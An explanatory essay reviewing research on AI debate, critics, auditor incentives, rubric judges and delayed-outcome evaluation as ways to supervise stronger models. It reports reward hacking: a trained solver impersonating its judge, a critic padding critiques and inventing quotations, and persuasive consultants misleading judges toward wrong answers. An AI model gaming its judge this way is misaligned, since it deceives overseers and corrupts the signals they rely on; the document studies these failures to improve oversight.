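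*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models, using questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. For comparison, some judges questioned a single *consultant*, a model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

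| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then used best-of-n sampling to make the models more persuasive, keeping whichever of several arguments was most likely to win over a judge. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. Both were optimised for persuasion, so the different effect on accuracy came from debaters having an opponent.

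A tool marked the debaters' quotations as genuine if they appeared in the story, so the judges could rely on some of the evidence without having read the text. In a debate about Bob's vote, nobody could quote from a reliable account of what each candidate would do in office.

Later experiments used questions closer to real disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved accuracy on factual claims by 6.9% among people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, while a single consultant lowered it by 1.3%.

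Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave 507 people claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The participants chose between two statements, read a debate between AI systems or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In the main comparison, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% to 48.8%). The improvement is encouraging, but random guessing would give 50%, so the judges would still give a developer very unreliable scores. When people answered a related question after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

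Debate did less for AI judges in the same study. When the researchers didn't give the models a starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a panel, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The opposite happened in more diverse panels. Among people, a weighted vote did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

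### When a critic helps

Judges can often see all the evidence but still be unable to assess it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this problem using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this debate with a setup in which a consultant defended its own solution, which is a fairer comparison than making the consultant defend an answer it might reject.

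The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The gain was 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken, and merely reported that the critic disagreed. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

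Developers could check both conditions before relying on a critic, but they would need solutions whose correctness they already knew. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

All of these experiments used debate to judge finished answers. Training is a harder test, because the models have thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems whose answers they knew but did not use in training. The model was the solver in some rounds and the critic in others. A weaker, fixed model then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

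Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by writing remarks that impersonated it. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such remarks. The judge's votes became a worse guide to correctness, and the solver's accuracy declined. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

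The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words. Against a judge that was weaker at reasoning, it made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage. Some other remedies made things worse. When the judge saw two solutions side by side, for example, the solver learned to exploit it faster.

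Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default produce players that fool the judge, unless developers restrict them. Developers can see that a critic is winning every round, but they need correct answers to know whether a restriction such as a word limit has kept the judge accurate. Kenton and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether debate training works where no such answers exist.

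### Rewards for the checker

A critic also needs a reason to keep checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of crime to a solver and an auditor. Suppose a convincing wrong answer earns the solver 2 extra points but loses it 10 if the auditor checks. Honesty and dishonesty then earn the solver the same on average when the auditor checks 2/10, or 20%, of answers. The auditor gains 10 points for catching a wrong answer, loses 5 for accusing an honest solver and loses 1 for every check. On average, it neither gains nor loses by checking when (10 − 1)/(10 + 5), or 60%, of answers are honest.

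Suppose the developers double the solver's penalty to 20. At the new balance, the auditor checks fewer answers, only 10%, and the solver is still honest 60% of the time.

Training may not reach or keep this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues use a third program to change both sets of rewards as the solver and auditor learn. On programming problems, their method reduced *hallucinations* (here, wrong answers the solver gave when it could have declined) by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried.

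A human still decides how good or bad each outcome is. In the simplest example, a correct answer that the auditor accepts is worth 1, declining to answer is worth 0.1, and a wrong answer that the auditor misses is worth −1. Another person might want more attempts and tolerate more mistakes. Tests can reveal the missed mistakes on a programming problem, but nobody can count them when a question has no answer key, so the third program would lack its most important input.

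### Rubrics and panels

A rubric for research reports might include points for describing the method, including failed experiments and considering other explanations. This gives a more detailed training signal than one overall verdict and lets reviewers see why a report got its score. But it also encourages stock sentences written to earn points, and it omits whatever its writers didn't foresee.

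A reasonable rubric can miss what a science problem is meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions that reach the correct answer by a shortcut. For example, a problem might test whether a model can analyse an equation, but the model may find the number by *bisection*, repeatedly halving an interval until it closes in on the answer. Every step is correct, so a rubric that checks for errors in the steps would give full marks. In the paper, only about 42% of the solutions that a step-by-step checker flagged for such shortcuts contained one.

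Developers often use AI judges to apply a rubric, but a panel of judges corrects few of its members' mistakes when the judges tend to make the same ones. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors in repeated votes by the same model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models on one benchmark, and about 0.7 for another family. With a correlation of 0.95, the majority of three is right only 70% of the time, so the two extra judges add almost nothing. Even panels that mixed different models did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

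*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 rubric verdicts that a specialised judging model had got confidently wrong. A panel of three large language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. No panel in the study clearly beat its best single member. When so many judges disagree with the answer key, the key may sometimes be wrong, and a person would have to check the cases to find out.

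### Waiting for the outcome

Some work becomes easier to judge later. A developer could score financial advice after five years instead of asking the client the same afternoon, and advice that merely sounded good would lose its advantage. A system can advise 10,000 clients at once, so the delay doesn't have to make the data scarce. But trial and error needs many rounds, and ten rounds would take fifty years. The developer would have replaced the model long before its first scores arrived.

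Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to avoid waiting for a project's results. Researchers can take a finished project whose results appeared after a model's training data ends, give the model the notes from halfway through, and ask it to continue. They can then check its work against the project's eventual findings. This could test whether an agent would have abandoned a promising idea that later failed.

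This kind of test can only include questions that somebody has since settled, and those may be the easier ones. It also can't show what would happen if people released a system more powerful than any before it. A client's later verdict can also be biased if the adviser has shaped the client's opinion in the meantime. Christiano's worry about systems that do well for a year but not for a century applies to any delay short enough to be practical.

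### Agents as researchers

Two reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that automated research works better when success can be measured. In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. In August, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, each of which came with a measure of success.

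We would expect this result if current agents are good at crisp tasks and worse at fuzzy ones. But there were only two case studies, and the questions may also have been harder. The rejection was itself a fuzzy judgement by people who had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Even so, an agent that finishes the engineering can look successful to anyone who checks only whether the code runs.

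A good score on a measure does not show that the measure itself is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe research in which agents try to increase the performance gap recovered, a measure that people designed. They expect that agents will eventually propose the measures too. A flaw in an agent's measure would affect every later project that used it, and reviewers might be less likely to notice the flaw than if a human colleague had proposed the measure. Similarly, for the ten failures, somebody has to judge whether a better score means that the failure has gone or that the measure no longer detects it.

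### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike has argued that people can supervise AI research because checking work is generally easier than producing it. A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve and a minute to check. If research were similar, people could reject bad proposals from an agent better at research than they are, and train it on their verdicts.

Wentworth argues that non-experts cannot pick out good experts. Someone who knows nothing about painting and hires two specialists to authenticate a portrait may get two confident, contradictory answers. The buyer can pay for a third opinion but still has to know whose opinion to trust. Similarly, a developer who doesn't understand alignment may be unable to tell whether an AI researcher is good or only convincing.

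The experiments give some support to both. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve only 67% of the problems on its own, yet with a critic's help it supervised a solver that reached almost 75%. But the judge had to say whether the final answer was right, so when it found a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have to work out the answer itself. That removes much of the advantage of checking. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* reports that AI judges tend to miss shortcuts in problems beyond their ability. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models' answers are harder to criticise, but that larger models are also better critics.

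Leike's argument is strongest when a fault is easy to recognise once someone has pointed it out. For example, a critic can supply an input that makes a program crash, and the judge only has to run the program on that input. Wentworth's argument applies when recognising a fault takes the same expertise as avoiding it, as it may when deciding whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a strong one.

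Bowkis and colleagues propose testing supervision methods directly. Researchers would choose tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, give the non-experts different kinds of help, and compare their judgments with the experts'. The results would show which kinds of help let people supervise work beyond their own knowledge. Applying those results to work that the experts also misjudge would rely on analogy.
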